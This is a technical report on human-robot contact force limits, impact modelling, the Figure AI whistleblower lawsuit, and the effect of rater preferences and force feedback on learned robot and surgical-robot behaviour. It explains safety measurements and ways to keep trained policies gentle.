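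A contact has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. If the corner of a metal part presses on the back of a hand with 50 N over an area 5 mm square, the force is about a third of the limit, but the average pressure is 50/0.25 = 200 N/cm², above the lowest pressure limit for the hand. The force limit matters more with a padded surface, because a soft, wide contact can still overload the tissue underneath.

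A force that is acceptable on one part of the body can be too high for another. A sustained push of 120 N, for example, is within the limit for the chest but nearly twice the limit for the face. Some simulations use a single limit of 200 N for the whole body, which is above the clamping limit everywhere except the back, shoulders, thighs and knees. Video and force logs are therefore useful together, since the log records how hard the push was and the video shows where it landed.

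The pressure limits come from tests in which researchers pressed on 100 volunteers until the feeling of pressure turned into the beginning of pain. DGUV set each pressure limit at the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below it. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries milder than the lowest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to rate injuries. A robot that stays within the limits may therefore still cause pain, but it should not cause injury.

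The doubling for brief impacts is the least certain part. DGUV took it from two earlier publications and considers it cautious, because the literature generally supports a factor above two. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, later projects with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation directly measured limits for blunt and semi-sharp impacts. The standards committees have those results and are to consider them in the next revision.

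### From impact speed to peak force

A simple model connects these limits to how fast a robot may move. It treats the struck body part as a mass behind a spring. As the robot hits it, the energy of their relative motion goes into compressing the spring:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = v\sqrt{\mu k}.$$

Here $v$ is the relative speed, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part and $F$ is the peak force. The combined mass $\mu$ depends on the person's mass $m_H$ and the robot's effective mass $m_R$:

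$$\mu = \frac{m_H m_R}{m_H + m_R}, \qquad m_R = \frac{M}{2} + m_L,$$

where $M$ is the mass of the robot's moving parts and $m_L$ is the payload. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass of 10 kg. The next table uses that arm, DGUV's stiffness values and the body masses in ISO/TS 15066.

| Contact | Mass of body part | Stiffness | Peak force at 1.0 m/s | Limit | Speed at the limit |
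|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 447 N | 280 N | 0.63 m/s |
| Upper arm | 3 kg | 30 N/mm | 263 N | 300 N | 1.14 m/s |
| Hand in free space | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 206 N | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand against a table | Cannot recoil | 75 N/mm | 866 N | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |

The force on a hand on a table is four times the force on a hand in free space, because the hand on the table cannot move away. After the first peak, the sustained force on the trapped hand must also stay below 140 N. For the forehead, with a mass of 4.4 kg and a stiffness of 150 N/mm, the formula gives 677 N at 1.0 m/s, about five times the clamping limit.

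The speed in the formula is the arm's speed relative to the person. If the arm moves towards a person at 1.0 m/s while the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the force on the chest is about 1,160 N, compared with 447 N if the person stands still.

The model doesn't account for motors that may keep pushing after the impact, which adds force, or for padding on the robot, which reduces it. It also leaves out sharp edges, which can push the pressure over the limit at a much lower speed than the table gives. The model is good enough for choosing a first speed limit, but a measurement should confirm that limit.

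In the same model, an impact lasts $\pi\sqrt{\mu/k}$ from first touch to separation. For the hand in free space, this is about 9 ms, short enough to fall between two frames of ordinary video.

### Measuring a contact

Technicians measure these forces by having the robot hit or squeeze an instrument instead of a person. The instrument has a force sensor behind a spring as stiff as the body part it represents, with a soft layer in front for some regions, and it also measures pressure. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), better known as ISO/PAS 5672, sets out the test methods, how to analyse the results and what the instrument must be able to do. The typical test below follows DGUV's guidance.

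1. **List the contacts.** From the risk assessment, pick the places where the robot could strike or trap someone. Hands and lower arms trapped against a fixture usually decide the design.
2. **Remove limits that do not count.** Switch off any limit on force or speed that is not a safety function, or test at the worst values the robot could reach without it. A safety function is one that the control system must carry out reliably enough for people to depend on it.
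3. **Choose the spring.** If the layout keeps the head and neck out of reach, the stiff 75 N/mm spring for the hand may be enough for every test. Contact with the forehead needs 150 N/mm.
4. **Record the contact.** Sample the signal at 1,000 Hz or more, then filter out frequencies above 100 Hz.
5. **Compare with both limits.** In a clamping test, the sustained force must meet the clamping limit and any initial peak must meet the limit for brief impacts. In a free impact, only the peak counts.

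If a contact presses too hard on a person, the designer first lowers the robot's speed and force limits. If the pressure is still too high, the designer has to change the robot's shape, for example by enlarging or padding the surfaces that touch the person.

Step 2 matters for learned policies because a policy is not a safety function, however gently it has behaved so far. If the policy usually moves the robot at 0.3 m/s but the safety controller would allow 1.0 m/s, the developer has to test at 1.0 m/s. The result then does not depend on the policy's usual speed. But retraining may still lead the robot to hold a tool at a new angle or to reach into a corner where it could trap a hand. DGUV lists a change of program among the events that can alter the contact loads, and it is sensible to treat every new version of a policy as a change of program.

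Free impacts are harder to measure than clamping, because an instrument bolted to a table can't recoil as an arm would. ISO provides for two methods: an instrument whose measuring unit can move, and a fixed instrument with a conversion of its reading. The spring model shows why the conversion matters. A fixed instrument acts like a body part of infinite mass, so its reading needs multiplying by

$$\sqrt{\frac{m_H}{m_H+m_R}}.$$

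For an upper arm and a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, the conversion factor is 0.48, so a reading of 400 N corresponds to about 190 N on a person. For the chest, the factor is 0.89. Without the conversion, the test overestimates the force on a person, which makes it more cautious.

### The 2025 standard and its scope

ISO published new editions of its main standards for industrial robots in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains that ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot installations, now includes the content of ISO/TS 15066. The European Union listed ISO 10218-2 under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows it can now presume that the machine meets whichever of the directive's safety requirements the standard covers.

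The table of contents of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists Annex L, on separation distance, as normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must comply with it. Annex M, on contact limits, and Annex N, on checking them, are informative, which means they are guidance. In practice, though, testers treat the contact limits as pass marks. The Danish Technological Institute offers tests for the 2025 standard that use the ISO/TS 15066 limits and the ISO/PAS 5672 methods (*Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*). Someone certifying a robot should take the final values from Annex M.

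The standard does not cover consumer products or workplaces that the public can enter. ISO/PAS 5672 and DGUV's guidance also exclude household robots, although testers may use the ISO/PAS 5672 methods on consumer robots where appropriate. But several companies want to put humanoid robots in homes, where a robot may hit a child's head. A developer can still use the formula and the limits, but they are based on volunteers and assumptions chosen to represent working life, and a home needs wider gaps and lower forces.

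### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A lawsuit against one of these companies, the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure AI, concerns both impact force and near misses. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming that it fired him for raising safety concerns.

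Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint. Gruendel alleges that in impact tests he ran in July 2025, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force of the pain threshold. He estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that near misses were occurring and that the company had no system to track them. In the one he describes, a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched the refrigerator beside them, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door.

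According to Landymore, in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, Gruendel set up an anonymous survey for employees to report injuries and near misses, and some reported them to him directly instead. The complaint also alleges that the chief engineer had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked.

Figure AI denies the allegations. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. As of early December 2026, none of the claims had gone to trial, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). The legal question is why Gruendel lost his job, according to the summary in DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), so the case could end without a finding on how dangerous the robot was.

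If the refrigerator incident happened as he describes it, the robot's force log would show a hard blow but not that someone was standing next to the door. If the fist had hit nothing but passed just as close to the employee, the log would show no contact. Employees' reports would then be the only record, unless the company was also tracking where people stood.

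## Asking raters for preferences without rewarding force

A developer who knows the safe limits for force and distance can still train a robot to exceed them if the reward depends on which clips raters like. The evidence that raters favour fast, decisive movement is mixed, and only some kinds of speed increase force, so training on their choices may not make the robot hit and press harder, as many people worry it will.

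### Whether raters prefer fast movement

The largest direct test found no overall preference between slow and fast movement. Hostettler (2024), in *The Influence Of Demographic Variation On The Perception Of Industrial Robot Movements*, showed 930 people a slow and a fast clip of an industrial arm and asked which they preferred. About half (49.6%) chose the fast clip. Among men, 56.6% chose the fast clip, while 57.4% of women chose the slow one. Age made a similar difference, with 53.9% of people aged 30 or under choosing the fast clip and 56.4% of older participants choosing the slow one. Every group preferred smooth movement to nervous movement.

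These differences are small. Age, gender and four other characteristics together explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in the choice of speed. Hostettler asked only about the movement, so the result does not show how much speed influences a rater judging whether the robot did its task well.

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm carry a cup to a handover point along the same path each time, varying only the timing. Forty people rated versions with different speeds and pauses, and another forty rated versions with different changes of speed. Faster movement made the robot look more confident, but not significantly more competent or natural. Pauses lowered all three ratings. Among the versions that changed speed, those that started fast and then slowed down rated highest on all three, and participants often commented that the robot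 was slowing down to hand the object over smoothly. This does not show that slowing down is better than a steady speed, because ratings generally fell as the number of speed changes rose.

People can also rate a robot worse for slowing down. In *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026), participants rated a robot that slowed down during an avoidance movement as more hesitant, fragile, weak and rough than one that sped up. The difference on the confident-to-hesitant scale was only about 0.3 points, roughly a third of a standard deviation. But a slower robot needs less room to stop, so raters who penalize hesitation near a person may be penalizing the safer movement. Viewers may accept slowing down more readily when they can see a reason for it, such as a handover.

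People who work in contact with a robot may want it to move faster. In *Leveraging Passive Compliance of Soft Robotics for Physical Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), over 60% of participants who carried an object together with a robot said it moved more slowly than they preferred.

Atreya and colleagues asked evaluators to run robots with learned policies, score each policy's progress, say which policy they preferred and explain in writing. Evaluators regularly gave two policies the same score but still preferred one. The paper prints seven explanations from such ties. In three of them, the evaluator's reason was rapid, decisive or direct movement. None of the seven mentions force, although one evaluator objected that the robot seemed to let go of an object too early.

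Raters' preferences disagreed with the progress scores in 11% of all comparisons, so in most cases favoring speed did not change which policy came out ahead. Disagreements may become more common as policies improve, because when both rollouts succeed, raters have little besides style to compare.

Overall, people fairly consistently see fast movement as confident, but they do not consistently prefer it.

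### Estimating speed from video

Raters who do want speed may misjudge it. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model wrote six reward functions at a time for simulated robots, and volunteers picked the best and worst of the resulting videos. Two of the robots, a humanoid and an "ant", had to run as fast as possible. Volunteers compared how long the robots took to cover the same distance and looked at their posture. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which describes the same experiment, warns that the humanoids could run in different directions, which may bias the estimates. One volunteer judged speed by how soon a robot left the picture, which could make a fast robot look slow if it ran towards the camera.

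The researchers give examples of such errors but do not measure their size. The humanoid's task score was 8.39 with the volunteers' choices, 9.23 when software chose by the exact task score, and 8.31 with no feedback. The volunteers appear to have added almost nothing, though scores varied widely between runs and the experiment with volunteers used a different language model from the one with software choices, so the differences could have other causes. The team left out another task, in which a robot dog followed random commands, because people could hardly tell from video whether it had obeyed.

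A developer who cares about speed can measure it without asking raters.

### How training enlarges a mild preference

A slight preference for speed still matters, because training can turn it into a large difference in behaviour. The figures here are an illustration and do not come from an experiment. Suppose that raters choose the faster of two otherwise equal clips 56% of the time. Under the standard choice model, the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds:

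$$R_{\text{fast}} - R_{\text{slow}} = \ln\frac{0.56}{0.44} \approx 0.24.$$

Now take a policy that starts out moving fast and slowly equally often, and train it with a restraint of $\beta = 0.1$. The formula for the best policy under that restraint gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{fast})}{\pi(\text{slow})} = e^{0.24/0.1} \approx 11,$$

so the trained policy moves fast about 92% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ it would match the raters' own split of 56 to 44, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it would move fast 99% of the time. The starting point matters as well. If the policy begins by moving fast in only 10% of rollouts, training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises that to 55%.

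The same calculation with Hostettler's figures shows how much could depend on who the raters are, if their tastes carried over to other clips.

| Raters | Chose the fast clip | Reward gap | Fast movement after training ($\beta$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 49.6% | −0.02 | 46% |
| Men | 56.6% | 0.27 | 93% |
| Women | 42.6% | −0.30 | 5% |
| Aged 30 or under | 53.9% | 0.16 | 83% |
| Aged 31 or over | 43.6% | −0.26 | 7% |

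A developer could end up with a fast robot by recruiting mostly young men, or a slow one by recruiting mostly older women, without meaning to choose a speed. Chance can have a similar effect. In 100 comparisons, raters with no preference would pick the fast clip at least 56 times about 14% of the time. Collecting more comparisons reduces that risk but does not remove a real preference among the raters.

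The illustration also assumes that the clips look equal apart from speed. If the fast robot often spills coffee in view of the camera, raters will mark it down, and the lower ratings can easily outweigh a gap of 0.24. Damage that raters can't see, such as a hairline crack, does not offset the gap.

### When faster movement means more force

Speed raises force most directly when the robot is still moving as it makes contact. In the spring model of an impact, peak force is proportional to speed, so doubling the speed doubles the force. At higher speed, a robot that stops when it senses contact also travels further before it reacts. Suppose it takes 50 ms to react and is pressing on a surface with a stiffness of 10 N/mm. At an approach speed of 50 mm/s, it moves another 2.5 mm in that time, which adds 25 N, compared with 12.5 N at half the speed.

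Moving a held object quickly also takes a firmer grip. The 200-gram object that needs about 2 N from each finger when held still needs about 3 N to accelerate upwards at 5 m/s². Participants in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues judged the carried object to be lighter when the robot moved faster, so raters may underestimate the danger of a fast-moving load.

But a robot can finish sooner and still touch things more gently. Suppose a gripper has to travel 60 cm. At a steady 0.3 m/s, it arrives after 2 seconds. If it covers the first 50 cm at 0.6 m/s and the last 10 cm at 0.1 m/s, it arrives after about 1.8 seconds, ignoring the time to change speed, and makes contact at a third of the speed. This is the fast-then-slow pattern that viewers rated highest among the changes of speed. A robot can also save time by pausing less or by grasping the object correctly on the first attempt.

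A robot can move slowly and still apply high force, like the nearly motionless arm that pushed on a blocked drawer with over 100 N. The robot's speed at contact is a much better guide to the force of an impact than the time it takes to finish the task.

### Time costs written by engineers

Some of the pressure towards speed comes from engineers rather than raters. In the reward that Amin and colleagues used for $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, engineers set a penalty of one point per time step, while raters supplied only the judgments behind the success label. Even if all the raters had preferred slow movement, the faster of two rollouts they labelled successful would have received more reward.

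The pressure was deliberate, because the team wanted robots to become faster and more reliable than people steering them by remote control. One of its two main measures was the number of successes per hour. The team also points out that operators' corrections cannot easily improve subtle qualities such as overall speed, so those improvements must come mostly from the reward.

The value function divides the predicted time to success by the length of the task's longest rollout, so that tasks of different lengths can be compared. If the longest rollout is 200 seconds, a robot that is 100 seconds from certain success has a value of −0.5, and one that is 80 seconds away has a value of −0.4. An action that saves 20 seconds raises the value by 0.1, whether the robot skips a pause or slams the filter holder into the coffee machine.

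A developer can make such a policy favour actions marked "good" more strongly by exaggerating how they differ from its ordinary actions. Amin and colleagues warn that strong exaggeration can drive actions to the extremes of their range and lead to aggressive behaviour. They found it easier to get good results by adjusting the threshold for marking an action as good. The paper's two main measures, success rate and successes per hour, cannot show whether the time penalty made contact rougher.

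A developer can limit the pressure by charging only for time beyond a target $T_0$:

$$\text{time cost} = \max(0,\ T - T_0).$$

With a target of 60 seconds and a penalty of one point for each second over it, successful rollouts of 40 and 60 seconds earn the same reward, while one of 75 seconds loses 15 points. A robot that meets the target gains nothing by going faster. The target has to allow enough time for careful handling, because if only a rough robot can meet it, the reward again favors rushing.

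### Designing the comparison

Four choices in designing a comparison can keep raters' preference for speed from influencing how they judge care. The evidence for most of them is indirect, because the available studies did not compare questionnaires by how well the answers matched measured force.

The first method is to pair rollouts that took about the same time, say within 10%, to complete the same part of the task. Raters then cannot choose by which robot finished first, as some of the evaluators at Atreya and colleagues' seven institutions seem to have done when progress scores were equal. Cutting the clips to the same length does not solve the problem, because the faster robot gets further in a two-second clip, which may look like better work. Matching leaves fewer usable pairs, and the choices then provide little information about total time, so the developer has to score that separately.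 Two rollouts of equal length can still differ greatly in their speed at contact, and raters should be free to judge that difference.

The second is to ask about the task and about care separately. *R2S-Eval* (2026) had annotators watch only the videos and make a single choice based on smoothness, continuity, task completion and "Force / Effort Control". All three annotators agreed on 78.5% of pairs in one set of 200 and 80.0% in another, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But in a third of the pairs one robot had succeeded and the other had failed, which made agreement easy, so these rates are not evidence that annotators could judge force.

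*Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also asked ten participants for a single rating that combined whether a movement was reasonable, whether it was stable, safe and repeatable, and whether it would make good training data. In 69.7% of comparisons, they preferred robot movements derived by software from videos of human hands over movements people had produced by remote control. Yet policies trained on the two kinds of data succeeded almost equally often, in 386 and 376 of 660 trials. The single rating cannot show whether participants saw safer movement or just smoother movement.

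Separate questions should help, because Zhou and colleagues found that speed changed how confident a robot looked without significantly changing how competent it looked. *MAPL* (2026) asks for separate preferences on the stability and smoothness of a robot dog, although its raters are language models reading the robot's data, so it does not show how people would answer. For a robot that handles objects, a developer could ask:

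1. Which robot did the task better?
2. Which robot treated the object more carefully? Look for bending, slipping, scraping or sudden jolts.
3. What did you see that decided your answer to question 2?

The second question lists visible signs because raters cannot see force itself. The third has some direct support from *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which collected more than 8,500 preferences between videos and found that requiring a written reason made the answers more accurate. The developer can also count how often raters give "faster" or "more confident" as a reason for choosing the more careful robot. By training a separate reward model on each of the first two questions, the developer can decide how much care should count instead of leaving that to each rater.

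The third choice is to play every clip at the robot's actual speed and lock that setting. The direct evidence is about the robot's speed, on which Hostettler's participants differed by age and gender. Faster playback could plausibly affect choices in the same way. Raters can still replay the contact in slow motion to look for a dent, but only after watching it at normal speed, because slow motion makes an impact look gentler.

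The fourth is to offer "I cannot tell" as an answer, because a rater who cannot tell but has to choose may pick the faster robot. Suppose the robot with the harder grip is always faster. Raters choose the gentle grip whenever they see damage, and otherwise choose the faster clip 56% of the time. If damage is visible in 5% of pairs, raters choose the gentle grip 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.44 = 47% of the time, so training favours the hard grip. Most choices go to the gentle grip only if damage is visible in more than about 11% of pairs.

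People use a neutral answer when they have one. About 13% of the comparisons in Shi and colleagues' study ended in "no preference", judging by the win rates they report with and without ties. *DAPPER* (2025) offered "Can't decide" to people who compared videos of a walking robot's body height and tilt, and used the answers to estimate how different two movements must be before people can tell them apart. A pilot with known grip forces could show in the same way whether the question about care is worth asking for a given object.

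"No difference" and "I cannot tell" need separate buttons. A rater who answers "no difference" can judge both results and values them equally, so training should move the two rewards closer together. "I cannot tell" carries no information about value. If the developer treats it as a tie, the reward model learns that a gentle grip and a crushing one are worth the same. It is better to leave those answers out of the fit, count them, and check the pairs against the robot's sensor data. If most answers about care are "I cannot tell", the developer should not use video to judge care in that task.

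## Giving operators force information while they act

An operator who steers a robot by video can misjudge force as easily as a reviewer can, but the operator still has time to correct the mistake. Policies learn by imitating operators, so they can learn any mistake that goes uncorrected.

Surgery is the longest-running test of how well people control force from video alone. The first surgical robots date from 1985. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console, watches the inside of the patient's body in 3D, and moves two hand controls that steer the instruments on the robot's arms. Until recently, the best-known system, Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci, did not let surgeons feel how hard the instruments pressed, so they learned to judge force from how tissue moved and stretched. Kneuertz, Mostellar and colleagues (2025) note in *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* that steady forces,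 and forces on tissue already under tension, are harder to judge this way.

### Grip force with and without touch

In *Multi-Modal Haptic Feedback for Grip Force Reduction in Robotic Surgery*, Abiri, Pensa and colleagues (2019) measured grip force during peg transfer, an exercise in which people pick up small pegs and move them to new positions. Six people using their own hands averaged 0.88 N. Fifteen people working through a da Vinci robot without feedback averaged 2.78 N, about three times as much.

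The lack of touch may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups used different tools and a soft fingertip may need less force to hold a peg than a narrow metal jaw does. The team's tests of feedback on the robot avoid this problem because the jaws stayed the same. Sensors on the jaws measured the grip force, and air pressure relayed the reading to the operator in two ways, by pressing on the fingertips and by making the hand control harder to close. Each method lowered the average grip force, and together they nearly halved it. That would leave it at around 1.4 N, still well above the force people used by hand.

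However, people dropped more pegs with both feedback methods switched on than with fingertip pressure alone. Abiri and colleagues think some people suddenly relaxed their hold when the control pushed back hard. In follow-up tests, training removed the habit.

The team also had novices and experienced surgeons handle pig bowel. Feedback lowered both the average and the peak grip force of the novices, but only the average for the surgeons. The surgeons' peak was about 4 N with or without feedback, and the novices matched that only with feedback. The surgeons had apparently learned to limit their peak force by sight, at least on soft tissue that visibly changes shape. But their average force without feedback was still high enough to cause damage. Earlier tests had found damaged tissue at average forces as low as 1.25 N.

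A hard grip can cause damage too small to see on video. *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function* describes a test in which surgeons moved grains of puffed rice with the Saroa, a Japanese surgical robot that can let the surgeon feel its grip force. Their mean grip force was 2.14 N with feedback off and 0.63 N with it on. An electron microscope showed forceps marks on most of the grains moved without feedback and on none of those moved with it.

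These results fit the wider literature. *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (Bergholz, Ferle and Weber, 2023) combined 56 papers that compared surgical robots with and without touch or force feedback. Feedback reduced average force and task time by 0.83 standard deviations each, and peak force by 0.69, so people generally did not have to work more slowly to use less force.

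### The da Vinci 5 on tissue models

Intuitive added force feedback to the da Vinci 5, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale in March 2024. Sensors at the tips of special instruments measure how hard each tip pushes or pulls, and the hand controls push back in proportion. The surgeon can set the feedback to low, medium, high or off. In July 2025 the FDA (2025) also cleared a gauge that shows the force on screen.

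Like a wrist sensor on a robot arm, these sensors do not measure how hard the jaws squeeze. A surgeon could therefore use the feedback to pull tissue gently and still crush it between the jaws.

Intuitive advertises "up to 43 percent less force" on tissue, a figure from preclinical tests, which involve no live patients. In one of two published tests, 28 surgeons performed three tasks with force feedback off and on. They pulled back a flap of pig or human cadaver tissue, cut a nodule out of a plant-based imitation organ, and stitched bowel, mostly from pigs. Average force fell most in pulling back tissue, by 43% at the high setting, from 3.25 N to 1.86 N. It fell by 28% in cutting and 32% in stitching. Peak forces fell by 36% to 55%, depending on the task. Intuitive funded the study and paid the surgeons to take part.

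The other test randomly assigned 29 novice surgeons to stitch with or without feedback. Servais, Rashidi and colleagues (2024), in *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, report these averages for pig tissue:

| Measure | Bladder, no feedback | Bladder, feedback | Aorta, no feedback | Aorta, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean force | 2.40 N | 1.71 N | 2.53 N | 1.80 N |
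| Errors | 1.76 | 0.59 | 1.14 | 0.38 |
| Time | 781 s | 659 s | 570 s | 460 s |

Novices with feedback used 29% less force on both tissues, made about a third as many errors, finished sooner and received higher ratings for technical skill. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison in which surgeons choose their own settings. Three of the five authors were consultants for Intuitive, and the other two were employees.

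### The da Vinci 5 in patients

Kneuertz and colleagues analysed 444 chest operations that 73 surgeons performed in the United States during the system's first 13 months. The median force at the instrument tips was 1.79 N with feedback off, 1.67 N at the low setting, 1.45 N at medium and 1.32 N at high. The median at the high setting was 26% lower than with feedback off.

The surgeons chose the settings themselves, so feedback may not have caused all of that difference. A surgeon might turn feedback up for delicate work that needs less force anyway. The surgeons had done a median of 592 earlier da Vinci operations, and newcomers might respond differently. The authors include Intuitive employees, and the data came from the company's systems. The analysis did not cover patient outcomes.

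*A pilot study on the impact of da Vinci 5's force feedback* (2025) covers 68 operations to remove part or all of the colon. Force tended to be lower at high feedback settings, but bowel recovery time and length of hospital stay did not differ significantly between settings. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

*Quantitative analysis of da Vinci 5 force feedback technology* (Nishi, Hirano and Ishiyama, 2026) examined 13 rectal cancer operations by one surgeon. For the instrument that held tissue out of the way, mean force was 3.07 N with feedback off and 2.03 N at the medium setting. For the instrument that pulled on tissue, the median peak fell from 36 N to 10 N. But the operations without feedback were the surgeon's first three in the series, so growing familiarity with the new system could explain part of the improvement. The peak values also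 need checking, because Kneuertz and colleagues report that the system does not quantify forces above 6.5 N. The surgeon never used the high setting because the resistance felt too strong for smooth pulling.

There is less evidence about grip force in patients. *First clinical application of a surgical robot with haptic force feedback function* reports a single chest operation with the Saroa, in which the surgeon's mean grip force was 3.01 N with feedback off and 1.62 N with it on.

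None of these studies shows that force feedback helps patients recover. Ohio State University, where Kneuertz works, says the team is now following more than 250 patients to compare recovery and complications. That work is part of a wider collaboration with Intuitive.

### Bleeding after operations on the womb

One trial, which had no control group, suggested that force feedback might have harmed patients. Surgeons used the da Vinci 5 on 53 patients before the FDA cleared it, and Intuitive compared the results over 30 days with those of the same surgeons' earlier robotic operations. Intuitive's summary for the FDA, reproduced in Innolitics' *da Vinci Surgical System Model IS5000, da Vinci Insufflator and Tube Set* (2024), reports more unplanned readmissions for vaginal bleeding with the new system. The trial had two readmissions and one repeat operation, all among the 21 gynaecology patients.

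The label therefore contraindicates (warns against) using the force-feedback needle driver, the instrument that holds the needle for stitching, in a hysterectomy (removal of the womb) or a myomectomy (removal of fibroids from the womb). It recommends a needle driver without force feedback for those operations. According to Intuitive's summary, conclusive data on safety and effectiveness were lacking. The restriction still applied on 31 July 2026, when the FDA (2026) cleared a software update for the system with the same wording.

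The summary does not identify a cause. Surgeons who felt the thread resist may have pulled their stitches less tight, but the published results include no test of this. Much of the result could also be due to chance, since two readmissions among 21 patients is a rate of 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 30%.

Other differences between the new system and the old one included an updated generator for electrosurgery, which uses electric current to cut tissue and seal blood vessels. *Vaginal Cuff Dehiscence* lists electrosurgery and an early return to normal activity among the suspected causes of a complication in which the stitched top of the vagina reopens after a hysterectomy. *Incidence and Prevention of Vaginal Cuff Dehiscence After Laparoscopic and Robotic Hysterectomy* estimates that this happens after one or two in every 100 hysterectomies done through small incisions.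 The papers show why bleeding after these operations could have causes other than the needle driver, though neither concerns force feedback.

The stitching tests on pig tissue could not have revealed this problem, because tissue removed from an animal does not bleed. Lower force was also treated as an improvement in these tests, although a stitch has to be tight enough to hold. A household robot must also apply enough force to close a jar or plug in a charger. For such tasks, the operator needs to know the minimum force as well as the maximum.

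### Speed, and what remains when feedback stops

People who practise with only video may become faster without becoming gentler. Cao, Machaca and colleagues presented an experiment on this at the 2017 meeting of SAGES, a society of surgeons. Eight novices used a da Vinci surgical robot to move a ring along a track 12 times and were told to finish as quickly as possible. Four wore devices that squeezed their wrists in proportion to the force on the track.

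Both groups became faster with practice, but neither group's force changed significantly between the first three attempts and the last three. The group with feedback used less force overall. It was slower at first, but by the last three attempts the difference in time was no longer significant. With only four people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a remaining difference in speed.

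If operators keep some of the gentleness they learn with force feedback, a developer might need the feedback only during practice. Klok, Smits and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of a Grasping Force Measuring Vibrotactile Feedback Add-On*, tested this with a handheld surgical grasper. They randomly assigned 18 people with no surgical training to practise with or without feedback. Participants had to place a silicone ring over a series of pegs while an elastic band pulled on it. The pull changed as the ring moved, so they had to keep adjusting their grip.

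In the feedback group, the grasper vibrated weakly when the grip reached 3 N and strongly above 4 N. This group used a lower mean force in all five practice trials and did not let the ring slip significantly more often. In a sixth trial without feedback for either group, the group that had trained with feedback still gripped less hard than the other group, and its grip force did not increase significantly.

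This is encouraging, but the final trial came straight after practice and used the same task, so it does not show how participants would grip a week later or with a different object. An operator who records demonstrations for months would probably need feedback throughout, or at least regular practice with it.

### Live health bars in simulation

Balaji and colleagues tested whether warning operators about damage leads to safer policies. In their simulator, *OopsieVerse*, force, heat and water can each lower an object's health score. People recorded demonstrations of five tasks: shelving a cereal box, lifting an egg, wiping a countertop, pouring water near objects it could damage, and adding wood to a fireplace.

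In half of the demonstrations, the operators saw only the video. In the other half, the screen also showed a live health bar for each object, and damaged objects could turn red. The bars covered objects outside the camera's view, so an operator could find out that a wine bottle had fallen behind the furniture.

The team trained policies on five versions of the data:

- Only the demonstrations recorded without health bars.
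- Only those recorded with health bars.
- All the demonstrations.
- All the demonstrations except those in which any object's health fell below 95.
- All the demonstrations, minus individual moments that led to too much damage within the next eight time steps.

They then ran each policy 30 times per task in simulation. They counted a rollout as safe if the robot completed the task and every object's health stayed above 95.

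The team removed nothing from the first two versions, so comparing them isolates the effect of live feedback. The policies trained on demonstrations with health bars completed substantially more rollouts safely. The operators' more careful handling carried over to the policies, even though the bars were not part of the policies' input.

Filtering software instead removes damaging behaviour after the operator has finished. It also raised safe completion substantially. The policy trained on the unfiltered demonstrations completed every countertop rollout, but only 35% of them safely. Policies trained on the filtered data completed slightly fewer tasks overall, perhaps partly because they had fewer examples to learn from.

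Both methods depend on the same damage formula, with limits set by hand. The formula controlled the health bars, determined which data to remove and scored the finished policies. If the limit for an egg were too high, operators would see a full health bar while cracking a real egg's shell, and the rollout would still count as safe in the test.

### The test on a physical arm

Balaji and colleagues also tested two sets of policies on a physical robot arm, without training them further. Each set made ten attempts to shelve a cereal box and ten to pour water. The team counted a trial as unsafe if, for example, the robot toppled a fragile object or spilled water on a laptop.

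| Result in 20 trials | No health bars, no filtering | All demonstrations, damaging ones removed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 14 (70%) | 15 (75%) |
| Completed it safely | 1 (5%) | 13 (65%) |
| Behaved unsafely | 15 (75%) | 3 (15%) |

A difference as large as 15 unsafe trials versus three would arise by chance in only about one in 3,000 such experiments. The success rates were nearly the same, so a developer who measured only task completion would have missed the improvement.

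But the test does not show how much live feedback contributed, because the two sets of demonstrations also differed in filtering. The safer policies learned from a mixture of demonstrations recorded with and without health bars, after the software had removed the damaging ones. The other policies learned only from unfiltered demonstrations recorded without the bars. The two sets may also have differed in the number of demonstrations.

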